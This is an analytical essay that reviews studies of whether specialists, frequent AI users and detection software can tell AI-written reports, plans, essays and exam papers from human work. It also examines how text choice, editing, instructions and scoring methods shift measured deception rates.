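The researchers tried to remove superficial clues to authorship. Every plan had the same four headings, at most five steps with an estimated duration for each, and a methods section of under 300 words. They used ChatGPT to correct typing and grammar mistakes in the human plans, telling it to change as little as possible, and gave all 32 plans the same layout.

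The judges were four faculty members or senior postdoctoral researchers, all co-authors of the paper. Like members of a typical grant panel, they knew enough physics to judge the plans but were not necessarily experts on each topic. They read all 32 plans, labelled each as human or AI, and scored its quality. Nobody told them how many plans of each kind there were.

The reviewers identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, which works out at 76 of 96 judgements and 23 of 32. The deception rate was therefore 21% and the human baseline 72%, which gives a d-prime of about 1.4. Their overall accuracy was 77%, barely above the 75% they would have scored by always answering "AI". But if the judgements were independent, the plausible range for their true d-prime is about 0.9 to 1.9, well above the 0 expected from guessing.

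Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%, so at least one would have scored higher by answering "AI" every time.

#### What gave the plans away

The reviewers wrote down reasons for their answers. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had a tight five-step structure, cited no papers, or gave unrealistic timelines in round numbers. They also noticed methods and tools that made no sense for the project, and buzzwords from machine learning.

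Specialists took a plan for human work when it cited papers by author and year, used "we", or kept to a narrow and feasible aim. Odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs" also suggested a human author. So did a reference to an experiment that pointed to an author at a particular institute, although this only helps readers who know where researchers in the field work.

The reviewers did not apply these cues consistently. One reviewer often took a feature as a sign of a human author when another took the same feature in the same plan as a hint of AI. Some of the cues also have little to do with the ability to plan research. The five-step limit, for example, came from the instructions, and a human author who followed them neatly might look like a machine.

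One reviewer guessed "AI" because they had "already selected two humans", not because of anything in the plan itself. The reviewer had apparently decided how many human plans to expect, although the researchers had not announced the numbers. Because this guess depended on earlier labels, wrongly labelling an earlier plan as human could have caused a second mistake.

#### Recognisable, but no worse

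On average, the four reviewers rated the quality of the human plans 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. DeepSeek's plans scored highest, at 3.74, and ChatGPT's lowest, at 3.25. The reviewers could often tell that a plan was written by AI, but they did not think the AI plans were worse overall, which is the reverse of what happened with Resident 1 in the spine study.

The averages hide large differences between projects. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight. The AI plans did best where the human plan was weak, and Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. The weakest human plan, for a project on pairs of black holes, scored 2.4.

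Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score. If the AI plans had all scored about the same, the correlation would have been close to −1 whatever the reviewers thought of the human plans. Still, the comparison depends on how much effort each human author put into a one-page study plan.

#### Two AI reviewers with perfect scores

Liu and colleagues also gave the plans to two AI systems, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, both newer than the models that had written them. Each classified all 32 plans correctly. Both cited many of the same cues as the physicists, including round timelines and a uniform five-phase structure. They also cited stock promises such as a "public white paper" as signs of AI, and specific numerical ranges as signs of a person.

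The plans therefore contained enough evidence to tell the AI ones from the human ones, and the physicists, like the medical experts in the Geneva study, missed some of it. But Liu and colleagues caution that a perfect score on 32 texts does not show that a detector is reliable. All 24 AI plans came from three models and one prompt, and the AI reviewers saw the whole set together. If the three AI plans for a project resembled each other, the human plan may have been easy to pick out.

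A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified all eight human plans but only 67% of the AI ones. Its overall accuracy was 75%, slightly below the physicists' 77% and the same as it would have scored by always answering "AI". But its d-prime was about 2.0, well above the physicists' 1.4, because it never labelled a human plan as AI. With only eight human plans, this advantage is very uncertain.

The AI reviewers also disagreed with the physicists about quality. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans an average of 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The gap was still about one point when Liu and colleagues had a related OpenAI system score all the plans before judging who wrote them, so labelling the plans first does not fully explain it.

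### Manuscripts at 54%, personal statements at 98%

In a 2026 study by Jain, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons read manuscripts of about 2,500 words and identified the author correctly only 54% of the time, according to *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of studies on whether people can recognise AI-generated material. One might expect specialists to do better with whole papers than with one-page plans, because a longer text gives its author more chances to slip up.

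By contrast, Goodman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Machine?*, found almost perfect detection in much shorter documents. They mixed 50 personal statements from applicants to the Mayo Clinic's physical therapy programme with 50 written by Google's Gemini. The applicants had written theirs in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, before ChatGPT existed. Two readers each judged all 100 statements, with accuracies of 97% and 99%.

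No statement fooled both readers. Goodman and colleagues report a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92. With equal numbers of each kind of statement, that means the two readers disagreed about four of the 100. One reader made three mistakes and the other made one, so all four must have been on different statements.

The type of document can't explain the whole difference in results, because some readers have struggled with personal statements as well as manuscripts. In *Death of the Personal Statement*, a 2026 study of applications to medical school, 17 admissions readers were right only 56% of the time, according to Ramos. In another study on Ramos's list, eight spine surgeons could not distinguish AI statements from those of real applicants for specialist training. The prompts and models also varied between studies, and Goodman's two readers may have been unusually good at spotting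 AI text, as some frequent users of AI are. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five such users was almost always right.

*Artificial intelligence as author* (Öztürk, Karahan and colleagues, 2025) also used a full manuscript, testing whether scientific reviewers would recognise a paper that GPT-4o had generated. According to Sharma's (2025) summary of the study, also titled *Artificial Intelligence as Author*, 78.6% of the 14 reviewers did not. This figure comes from a single AI-written text, with no human papers for comparison, and that manuscript may have been more convincing than most.

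### What a review of 30 studies can support

Ramos tried to bring results like these together in a review. Ramos searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. The search returned 22,541 records. Ramos went through them in order of relevance and stopped after 1,200, because the last 100 contained nothing suitable. Ramos then read 44 papers in full and kept 30.

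The collection includes the five clinicians with their spine reports, adults choosing phone wallpapers, and children aged 6 to 10 looking at pictures. Ramos sensibly did not calculate a combined estimate for such a varied collection, but still concluded that people in general do not reliably beat chance.

That conclusion rests partly on confidence intervals, which show the range of true accuracies that could plausibly have produced each result. Ramos counts a result as above chance if the whole interval lies above 50%. Only 8 of the 34 results meet this standard, including 2 of the 24 for text.

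The intervals use the number of raters as the sample size, as if each rater had judged only one text. Goodman's two readers made 200 judgements and got 196 right. Ramos's method treats this as 98% accuracy in a sample of two, which gives an interval that starts at about 33%. Two of the most accurate readers in the review therefore do not count as better than chance.

Ramos's list also includes two expert poetry critics who both correctly picked out one AI-generated poem. This is weak evidence, since two people guessing by coin toss would both be right a quarter of the time. But by Ramos's method, the critics' interval starts at about 34%, slightly higher than the interval for Goodman's readers, who gave 196 correct answers. No study with fewer than four raters could pass, because even three raters who never made a mistake over a thousand texts each would have an interval starting at 44%.

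Ramos was right not to treat all the judgements in a study as independent, but a better method would use the differences between raters. Goodman's readers scored 97% and 99%. Even with only two readers, a standard interval based on that difference has a lower limit of about 85%. The calculation is rough, because such intervals work poorly for scores close to 100%, but it leaves little doubt that the readers could tell the statements apart.

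The same choice affects the 58% average that Ramos gives for texts used to judge an author's expertise, such as personal statements, essays and manuscripts. Ramos weights the seven studies by number of raters, so the average mostly reflects the studies with the most raters. Goodman's study contributes 2 of the 178 raters, or about 1%. A study of 60 trainee teachers, who judged school essays with 49.9% accuracy, contributes a third.

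The review also compares every result with 50%, whatever the base rate. The 78% it lists for the spine study is above 50% but below the 83% that always answering "human" would have scored. The review mixes overall accuracy with accuracy on machine texts alone. Its lowest figure, 28%, is how often 20 language instructors recognised a machine translation. Ramos gives no human baseline for that figure.

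Ramos also counts 17 of the 30 studies as expressing doubt that people can beat chance. This count depends on how researchers described their results. One of the 17 tested 63 university lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. The paper describes this as "only slightly better than chance", and the d-prime of about 0.5 indicates that the lecturers had a little skill. Another of the 17, on cloned voices, describes people as "poorly equipped" to detect them, although its result is one of the eight that are above chance by Ramos's own intervals.

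The review is most useful as a list of recent studies. In most of its text studies, average accuracy was near 50% or slightly above, and results like Goodman's are rare. An editor or admissions officer would therefore be unwise to assume that an ordinary specialist will notice AI writing.

The review does not support the stronger claim that specialists cannot tell machine-written reports from human ones. Many of its intervals are so wide that they include both guessing and considerable skill. By Ramos's method, the interval for the five clinicians in the spine study runs from about 36% to 96%. The review also searched only one database, covered about 5% of the records returned, and does not list the study of frequent AI users.

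Ramos acknowledges that the accuracy figures rest on the assumption that raters within a study are about equally good. In the spine study, raters' accuracy ranged from 66% to 94%, and only the orthopaedic surgeon matched the average of 78%.

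## Knowing the subject and knowing machine writing

A specialist judging whether a person or a machine wrote a report can draw on two skills. Subject expertise lets a radiologist notice an implausible finding or an important omission. Familiarity with machine writing, gained by using or studying language models, helps a reader notice words and habits typical of AI. Researchers usually recruit judges for their subject expertise, so the judges may know very little about the machine, like the jury Turing imagined.

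The best evidence that familiarity with machine writing matters comes from an experiment with magazine and newspaper articles, which anyone could understand.

### Five readers who were hard to fool

Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, who wrote *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge 300 non-fiction articles, typically about 700 words long. Half came from American publications such as *National Geographic* and *The Wall Street Journal*. For the other half, the researchers gave a language model the title and subtitle of each published article and had it write one of similar length. The freelancers labelled every article as human or AI and explained each decision in a paragraph, without being told which answers were right.

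The researchers began with five freelancers and 60 of the articles. Four of the five either did not use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. These four labelled 43% of the AI articles and about 48% of the human ones as human, which gives a d-prime of about 0.1. They were close to guessing, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Two of them wrote for a living, so experience with human prose was not enough to tell the articles apart. Another, who worked in finance, used chatbots every day, but not for writing.

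The fifth freelancer edited AI-generated text every day and judged 58 of the 60 articles correctly. To find out how well people can do at best, Russell and colleagues looked for more people like this one. They found ten who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers, and tested them on five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five of the ten judged at least four articles correctly. Four of those five people then scored 90% or more on the full set of 60 and joined the fifth freelancer on a panel of "experts".

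| | AI articles labelled human | Human articles labelled human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 5 of 150 | 140 of 150 | 95% |
| Annotator 2 | 18 of 150 | 132 of 150 | 88% |
| Annotator 3 | 61 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 79% |
| Annotator 4 | 4 of 150 | 141 of 150 | 96% |
| Annotator 5 | 10 of 150 | 148 of 150 | 96% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 99.7% |

The majority vote of the five annotators misclassified one of the 300 articles. It remained accurate on articles that the researchers had altered to sound more human, and on articles by Claude, which four of the annotators had never used.

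The panel's results on the first 60 articles are biased in its favor, because the researchers chose its members for doing well on those articles. But the other 240 were new to everyone, and the panel's vote was right about 239 of them.

The selection limits what we can conclude from the result about people who use AI for writing. Six of the ten recruits did not make the panel, so frequent use doesn't guarantee skill. Some of the six may still have been quite good, since someone who is right 70% of the time on such difficult articles would fail the five-article test almost half the time.

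### What the panel noticed

The annotators mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed formulaic sentences, lists that always had three items, and quotations in which every supposed expert sounded the same. One annotator suspected an article about penguins because of an attempted joke that the birds "stand on their own flippers".

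The four freelancers who did not write with AI also paid attention to vocabulary, but they took any fancy word as a sign of AI. They attributed text with a neutral tone to AI and expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when in fact AI wrote more grammatically.

Members of the panel relied on different clues. Only Annotator 1 noticed that AI articles kept reusing the same names for people. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The range of clues helps explain why the panel's vote did better than any one member. A journal that sends a paper to a single reviewer relies only on the clues that person notices.

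None of this required knowledge of the subject. Factual accuracy did not seem to be an important clue for the annotators, so Russell and colleagues did not study it.

Annotator 3, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, identified all 30 of Claude's articles as AI. Two models later, the copyeditor labelled 25 of the 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI system, as human. In the last batch, which the researchers had designed to sound human, the copyeditor labelled all 30 AI articles as human. The copyeditor had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of human writing, and o1-pro used them often. A study that relied on this reader alone could have reported a deception rate of 0% or 100%, depending on the batch. The other four annotators still recognised at least 87% of the AI articles in both the o1-pro batch and the last one.

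### Practice, feedback and time spent with chatbots

Earlier research had suggested that recognising AI text was hard to learn. Clark, August and colleagues recruited 780 people for *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each person five short stories, news articles or recipes. Readers were right 58% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 50% when they came from its successor, GPT-3. In the GPT-3 test, they labelled nearly two-thirds of the texts as human, whether a person or GPT-3 had written them.

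The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on new readers. Accuracy on GPT-3's texts rose to 52% with written advice about what to look for, 55% with three practice texts that included answers and explanations, and 53% with three pairs of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts improved accuracy significantly compared with no training.

Many readers had mistaken ideas about what a machine could write. One decided that a person had written a story because they thought a machine would not understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written it. Readers also cited spelling mistakes, formality and clarity as evidence of both human and machine writing. After the practice texts, the share of their reasons that concerned content rather than form rose from 25% to 50%, but their accuracy improved only slightly.

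Longer practice with feedback helps more. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who learned the answer after each pair were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those who did not. Only the group with feedback improved during the experiment. Participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain, and were then right less than half the time.

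Milička and colleagues also asked participants how often they used AI, but the answers did not predict accuracy in either group. This seems to conflict with the results from Russell's panel, but the difference may lie in how people use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheet help may pay no attention to its prose. Someone who edits AI text for a living has to study it closely and already knows where it came from, which is similar to getting feedback after every guess. Neither study tested this explanation, but it would also account for the freelancer in finance who used chatbots daily and could not recognise their writing.

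### How much does knowing the subject help?

The German study *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, Maier and colleagues, 2025) compared subject expertise with skill in analysing texts. Twenty-two medical experts, mostly paediatricians, and 13 humanities scholars read pairs of medical essays, one written by a student and the other by ChatGPT from the same title and outline. The medical experts identified ChatGPT's essay 72% of the time and the humanities scholars 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

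That difference could easily be due to chance. The physicians' odds of being right could plausibly have been anywhere from half to almost four times those of the humanities scholars, so the study can't rule out a real advantage for either group. The physicians did slightly better on topics close to their specialty (18 of 24 correct) than on less familiar ones (13 of 19), but this difference was not significant either.

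The reasons participants gave are more informative. Doru and colleagues collected 187 reasons, and only three, all from medical experts, concerned errors in content. Both groups mostly discussed repetition, wording, layout and whether the argument was coherent, which a reader can judge without medical training. The medical experts may have found few medical errors, or may not have looked for them when asked who wrote the essay.

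In a small 2023 study, *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, 7 of 13 reviewers recognised ChatGPT's abstract on a more familiar topic, and only 4 of 13 did so on the topic they knew least. This fits the idea that subject knowledge helps, but the difference is only three people. The reviewers did better when they could also see the introduction and reference list, identifying about two texts in three.

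Subject expertise can help when a machine makes mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Some of the physicists who judged research plans, for example, noticed methods that made no sense for the project. But such mistakes become rarer as models improve, and a specialist with no other clues may have to guess.

That may be what happened to the eight urologists in *Confidence without consensus?*, who judged abstracts by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, three models from 2026. Excluding the few "unsure" answers, they labelled 51% of the AI abstracts and 62% of the human ones as human, which gives a d-prime of about 0.3. For Claude alone the deception rate was 60%, almost the same as the rate for human abstracts. The reviewers agreed about authorship no more than chance would predict, so they do not seem to have shared any useful clue. The only one who had finished specialist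 training was right 55% of the time, and the seven trainees were right 52% of the time.

The researchers asked the urologists how often they used language models, but the paper does not report whether the frequent users did better. An essay contest at the medical journal *Stroke* offers a hint. *Confidence without consensus?* reports that the contest's reviewers were right exactly half the time. However, *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, a study of Japanese texts, notes that the editorial board members who had used language models were more accurate than the others. All of them were specialists, so the difference suggests that experience with AI helped them in a way that medical knowledge did not.

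### A correlation of 0.35

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, appear to offer evidence from a much larger study that knowing a subject matters. They asked 1,054 people to rate news texts on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". They report that "domain expertise" predicted accuracy with a correlation of 0.35, a moderate association that accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

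The researchers use "domain expertise" to mean how familiar participants said they were with fake news. This is different from knowing the articles' topics or knowing how AI writes. The questionnaire also covered familiarity with AI, which would have been more relevant, but the researchers report no correlation for it.

The bigger problem is that about 98% of the texts came from AI, so a participant who answered "machine" every time would have been right about nearly all of them. People who know a lot about fake news may be more suspicious of what they read. If so, this response bias could produce the correlation even if they were no better at telling the two kinds of text apart. The correlation might also reflect real skill, but the test included too few human texts to check this reliably.

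Loth and colleagues' reported numbers are also inconsistent. They say every participant judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, but they report only 2,318.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

Software can often recognise AI text that people can't. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2020) showed that a change to a model can make its text harder for people to recognise but easier for software.

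A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and its users can decide how to choose from the list. If the model may choose any word, it will occasionally pick a very unlikely one and write something odd, which people notice. Restricting it to the 40 most likely words prevents many of these mistakes. But the model then uses common words too often, and software can detect this by counting. The researchers tested GPT-2 with three rules for choosing words:

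| Words that GPT-2 could choose from | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of software |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 most likely | 64% | 88% |
| The most likely, up to a combined probability of 96% | 77% | 81% |
| All words | 71% | 79% |

The people in the table were university students who had first gone through ten examples together. The best of them were right at least 85% of the time, while untrained workers on Mechanical Turk were right close to 50% of the time. People were least accurate, and software most accurate, on the version of GPT-2 in the first row. A researcher who tested that version only on people would have concluded that its text was the most human of the three.

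The software also did poorly on text unlike the text it had learned from. Ippolito and colleagues trained a separate detector for each rule, and the one trained on text whose words were each chosen from 40 candidates was right only 44% of the time on text without that restriction. More recently, *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found a similar problem with detectors that use features of language. When both the model and the type of text were new to the detector, its average score ranged from 43% to 81%, depending on the type of text.

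Commercial detectors now do much better than this. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews, extracts from novels and résumés. The AI passages came from four models current at the time. A detector gives each passage a score and, like a human reader, needs a cut-off for calling it AI. The best detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse on passages of medium length or longer. It was also the only one that could detect AI text reliably while wrongly flagging no more than 0.5% of human texts. RoBERTa, the only free detector tested, did badly enough that Jabarian and Imas consider it unsuitable for high-stakes use.

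Pangram's results may not carry over to medical reports or scientific papers, which were not in the test. Still, AI systems identified the author of every physics plan that had confused the physicists, and the urology abstracts contained evidence that their readers missed. GPT-5.5's abstracts had an average of 66 numbers, compared with 30 in the human ones, so a simple count would probably have picked out many of them. All the AI abstracts were between 241 and 377 words, while the human ones ranged from 135 to 572. The urologists often said they suspected AI because an abstract lacked concrete detail, although the AI abstracts had more numbers on average than the human ones.

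A panel of specialists can therefore fail to distinguish a text from human work even when it contains clear marks of its origin. If the specialists know their subject but are unfamiliar with machine writing, "AI fooled the experts" means that the text looked normal to them and they did not know what other signs to look for. An editor can reasonably conclude that similar reviewers will often miss AI writing. To claim that the text is generally indistinguishable from human work, researchers would also need to test it on people who edit AI writing every day and on a good detector.

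## How the choice of texts and instructions changes the rate

Researchers can get very different deception rates from the same readers and the same language model, depending on which texts they use and what they tell the readers.

### Who else worked on the machine's text

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound*, trained a model to write reports on ultrasound scans of the liver, gallbladder and nearby organs. The model worked from the images, whereas in the lower-back study people gave ChatGPT the findings. For each of 60 patients, radiologists saw the model's report next to the original one by a radiologist and tried to tell which was which. They were right 85% of the time.

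For a second test, a radiologist with seven years of experience after specialist training edited the model's reports on other patients. The editor corrected mistakes in the findings, their location and their severity, added missing findings, and improved the wording. This took an average of 68 seconds per report. Six new radiologists then compared the edited reports with the originals and were right only 46% of the time.

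That 46% measures what the model and an experienced radiologist can produce together. The editor had removed the mistakes that would show how well the model reads a scan. A much worse model could have achieved the same score if the editor had spent longer on each report. A record of the editor's corrections would be better evidence of the model's competence. An automated check that Guo and colleagues ran on the unedited reports is also better evidence. It compared the reports' factual claims with those in the radiologists' originals, and their best model scored about 0.61 out of 1.

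In their abstract, though, Guo and colleagues call the model's reports "indistinguishable from expert-written versions" and do not mention the editing. That claim is too strong even for the edited reports, because the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 62%.

The two tests also used different readers and patients, so editing may not explain the whole drop from 85% to 46%. A better experiment would randomly assign readers to edited or unedited versions of the same reports. It would also have the editor revise the human-written reports, since readers might otherwise take the editor's style as a sign of a human author.

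Researchers can also raise the deception rate without editing the text, by generating several versions of a report and using the most convincing one. Suppose readers can tell a model's typical reports from human ones with a d-prime of 1.5, as Gao's reviewers could with ChatGPT's abstracts. If researchers keep the most human-seeming of ten versions of each report, the chosen versions will seem about 1.5 standard deviations more human than typical ones, which would eliminate the difference between human and machine reports. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the researchers' impressions would only partly match the readers'. Liu's team avoided this problem in the physics study by keeping the first answer from each AI system.

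Instructions to the model can matter just as much. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt roughly doubled the share of games in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human. The physics study used one prompt for all its AI plans. If that prompt had asked for citations, uneven timelines and the word "we", it might have removed several of the clues the physicists relied on.

### What the human texts contribute

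A deception rate also depends on the human texts, because readers compare human and machine writing even when they see one text at a time. Many hospitals use report templates with fixed headings and standard phrases, which remove clues that layout and vocabulary could give. The original ultrasound reports followed such a template, and the model had learned from thousands of them.

The radiologists still recognised most of the unedited reports, even though sharing a template should push d-prime towards zero, so they must have relied on something other than the format. Factual mistakes and missing findings are likely clues, since the reports became hard to recognise once the editor had fixed these. But the editor also changed the wording, so we can't be sure.

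Correcting the language of human texts can also make them harder to recognise. In the physics study, ChatGPT fixed typing and grammar mistakes in the human plans, which may have removed small quirks that would have helped reviewers. This would lower the human baseline, and showing some reviewers the uncorrected plans would reveal by how much.

The effect of hurried or careless human texts depends on what readers expect. Readers who take typos as a sign of a human writer will easily recognise such texts as human. But the four freelancers who did not write with AI expected people to write more grammatically than machines, so careless human writing would probably have misled them.

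Some of the texts classed as human may be machine-written, because researchers who collect essays or abstracts written since late 2022 can rarely be certain that nobody used a chatbot. The invented Panel A, for example, labelled 95% of human reports and 50% of machine-written reports as human. If a fifth of its "human" reports had come from a machine, the panel would label only 86% of the supposedly human reports as human. Its d-prime would appear to fall from 1.6 to 1.1, although its members were judging as well as before. Goodman's team avoided this problem by using personal statements written before ChatGPT's release.

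### Letting readers see the scan

If machine-written reports contain more mistakes than human ones, letting readers check each report against the scan should help them spot the machine-written ones and lower the deception rate.

In the ultrasound study, radiologists judged each pair of reports from the text alone and then again with the images. Across edited and unedited reports, accuracy was 61% without the images and 69% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimates are very imprecise, with a plausible range of 34% to 98% for text alone. Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe access to images as a significant improvement in a figure caption, which contradicts their results section.

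The more experienced radiologists went from 56% to 69% when they had the images, while trainees went from 68% to 64%. We would expect this if it takes experience to spot a report's mistakes by looking at the ultrasound scan, but these differences were not significant either. The participants also always saw the images second, so any improvement could partly come from rereading the reports.

Combining edited and unedited reports makes it harder to see whether scans help readers identify machine-written reports, because readers will find few mistakes in a report that an editor has corrected. A comparison using only unedited reports would be more useful. Even then, the scans would help only if the machine made more mistakes than the radiologists. If the two were equally accurate, readers could not tell who wrote a report by checking it against the scan.

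### Telling readers that a machine may be involved

In a 2026 study by Kober and colleagues, 21 women chatted by text with a person or an AI and later guessed which it was. According to Ramos, they were right 85% of the time when they knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI, and 52% when they did not.

A warning lets people test their partner and watch for odd replies. Without one, they have to judge from memory a conversation they had no reason to examine. A warning can also make people more suspicious of everyone, which would lower both the deception rate and the human baseline. But if half the partners were people, suspicion alone could not have raised accuracy to 85%.

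With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. It may also be smaller for written reports, because a specialist who learns only afterwards that a machine might be involved can reread the report.

A much larger experiment, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, is consistent with the result for people who weren't warned. Its 786 participants worked in online groups on analytical, creative and ethical tasks, without knowing that some of their teammates were AI agents. When they were asked afterwards who was human, they did no better than chance, although the conversations contained information that could have helped them. The experiment can't show how much a warning would have improved their answers.

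### Sixty-three exam papers that nobody was looking for

Participants in both of those studies eventually had to say who was human. Teachers, editors and doctors usually read without being asked that question. Unprompted detection means noticing machine authorship when nobody has asked about it.

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, measured the deception rate at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They created accounts for 33 invented psychology students and used them to submit 63 exam papers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Real students submitted another 1,134 papers for the same five exams. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a short instruction, kept every answer, and made almost no changes beyond deleting reference lists and formatting the essays. The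 markers did not know about the experiment.

The markers reported concerns about four of the 63 papers, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two cases, so the undetected share rises to 97% if only explicit suspicions of AI count. On average, GPT-4's grades were about half a degree class (roughly five percentage points) higher than the real students'. The exception was a final-year exam with only three AI essays, which scored towards the lower end of the students' range.

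Nearly all the markers knew that students might use AI, and their general guidance on misconduct was to watch for answers that seemed "too good to be true" or cited irrelevant sources. Some put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with papers they found suspicious.

The 94% is the share of GPT-4's papers that markers did not report as AI-written, so it is not a deception rate, which would count only papers they judged to be human-written. A marker may not think about AI at all while grading, or may suspect it but decide that the evidence does not justify reporting a student for misconduct. If markers suspected AI in 30% of GPT-4's papers but reported only one in five of those, 94% would go undetected. In a laboratory test, where a wrong guess would harm nobody, the same markers might label all the suspicious papers as machine-written, and the deception rate would be 70%.

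The experiment also lacks a proper human baseline. The real students' papers cannot serve as one because, according to Scarfe and colleagues, many of those students probably used AI too. A marker who reported one of those papers could have been raising a false alarm or correctly detecting AI use.

A university can still use the undetected share to estimate how often its existing procedures will catch AI-written work. The share does not show that the markers would have failed to recognise GPT-4's papers if asked to look for them. In a typical laboratory study, by contrast, readers know they are looking for AI, so the study will probably underestimate how often machine-written reports go unnoticed in ordinary work.

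*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviews in which customers suggest that AI wrote a book, using a sample of books about AI and machine learning. Many people who buy such books probably use language models a lot, which might help them recognise machine writing. But their accusations may be correct or mistaken, and the study leaves open how many are correct. Scarfe and colleagues, by contrast, knew that the 63 papers they had submitted were machine-written.

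### Asking questions and reading someone else's

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Jones and colleagues showed new judges the transcripts of earlier Turing-test conversations. These judges, who could not follow up on a strange answer, were right 48.6% of the time, while the people who had asked the questions were right 64.8% of the time.

The readers labelled the most successful version of GPT-4 as human 78% of the time and real people as human 58.2% of the time. That gives a d-prime of about −0.6. D-prime was also negative for GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's experiment.

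The questioners and the readers came from different populations, so the gap of 16 percentage points may partly reflect differences between the two groups. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning people from a single population to ask questions or to read.

Specialists who judge written reports have even less evidence than readers of the transcripts, which at least contained someone's questions. A study could partly make up for this by letting specialists send each author one follow-up question, such as why a report recommends a second scan. The human authors would then have to be available to reply, so researchers could not use a set of old reports from a hospital database.

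### Pairs, single texts and rating scales

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) notes that some researchers show a human and a machine text side by side, while others show one text at a time. Pairs make the task easier because readers can compare the two texts. In signal detection theory, an unbiased reader with a d-prime of 1 is right about 69% of the time on single texts and 76% of the time on pairs.

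Accuracy on pairs of texts can't be compared directly with accuracy on single texts. The radiologists who recognised unedited ultrasound reports 85% of the time judged them in pairs. With their d-prime of about 1.5, they would be only 77% accurate on single reports. The physicists who judged research plans one at a time were also 77% accurate, so the two groups may have been about equally good at recognising AI-written text.

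Asking readers to pick the human text from a pair removes the effect of a general leaning towards "human", but it also prevents them from saying that both texts look machine-written. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, judges had to choose which of two opinion pieces was "written by a human", even if they correctly recognised that both writers had used an AI chatbot. Each piece was scored from 0 to 1 for how closely it copied one of the chatbot's replies. The average was 0.95 for writers who had seen a warning about AI detection and 0.98 for the others.

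The wording of the question can also matter in paired tests, as Zhao and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4 to look for either the AI or the person. In the ultrasound study, Guo and colleagues describe the radiologists' task in one place as picking out the AI report and in another as picking out the human one.

Other studies use a rating scale, which means that somebody has to decide which ratings count as "human". Suppose that specialists rate 100 machine-written reports as follows:

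| Rating | Reports |
|---|---|
| Definitely human | 20 |
| Probably human | 30 |
| Unsure | 20 |
| Probably machine | 20 |
| Definitely machine | 10 |

The deception rate is 20% if only "definitely human" counts, 50% if "probably human" also counts, and 70% if every report that readers did not call machine-written counts. Researchers should therefore choose the cut-off before they see the ratings. They should also publish the ratings of the human texts, so that others can calculate d-prime at each cut-off.

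### Length, time and the expected share of machine texts

If each passage adds independent evidence of similar strength, d-prime grows with the square root of the text's length, so a reader who is right 60% of the time on 250 words would be right 69% of the time on 1,000 words. A reader who doesn't know what to look for has a d-prime of zero and gains nothing from a longer text, which may be why the surgeons in Jain's study did so poorly on manuscripts of 2,500 words.

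The exam experiment gives no evidence that markers found longer papers easier to recognise. They reported four papers, all from exams with short answers, and none of the 17 AI essays. With only four reports, though, this would happen about one time in four even if both types were equally easy to detect.

In the transcript experiment, judges were less accurate on longer conversations, but the paper cautions that length itself may not have caused the errors. Questioners who quickly spotted a machine may have had little reason to keep talking, so easy cases would tend to produce short transcripts and difficult cases long ones.

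Length can also be a clue. When Scarfe and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers of a certain length, its short answers came out too long and its essays too short. They therefore asked for 160 words when the limit was 200, and for 2,000 words when the limit was 1,500. If they had asked for the actual limits and used the results, markers might have noticed the odd lengths before considering the content.

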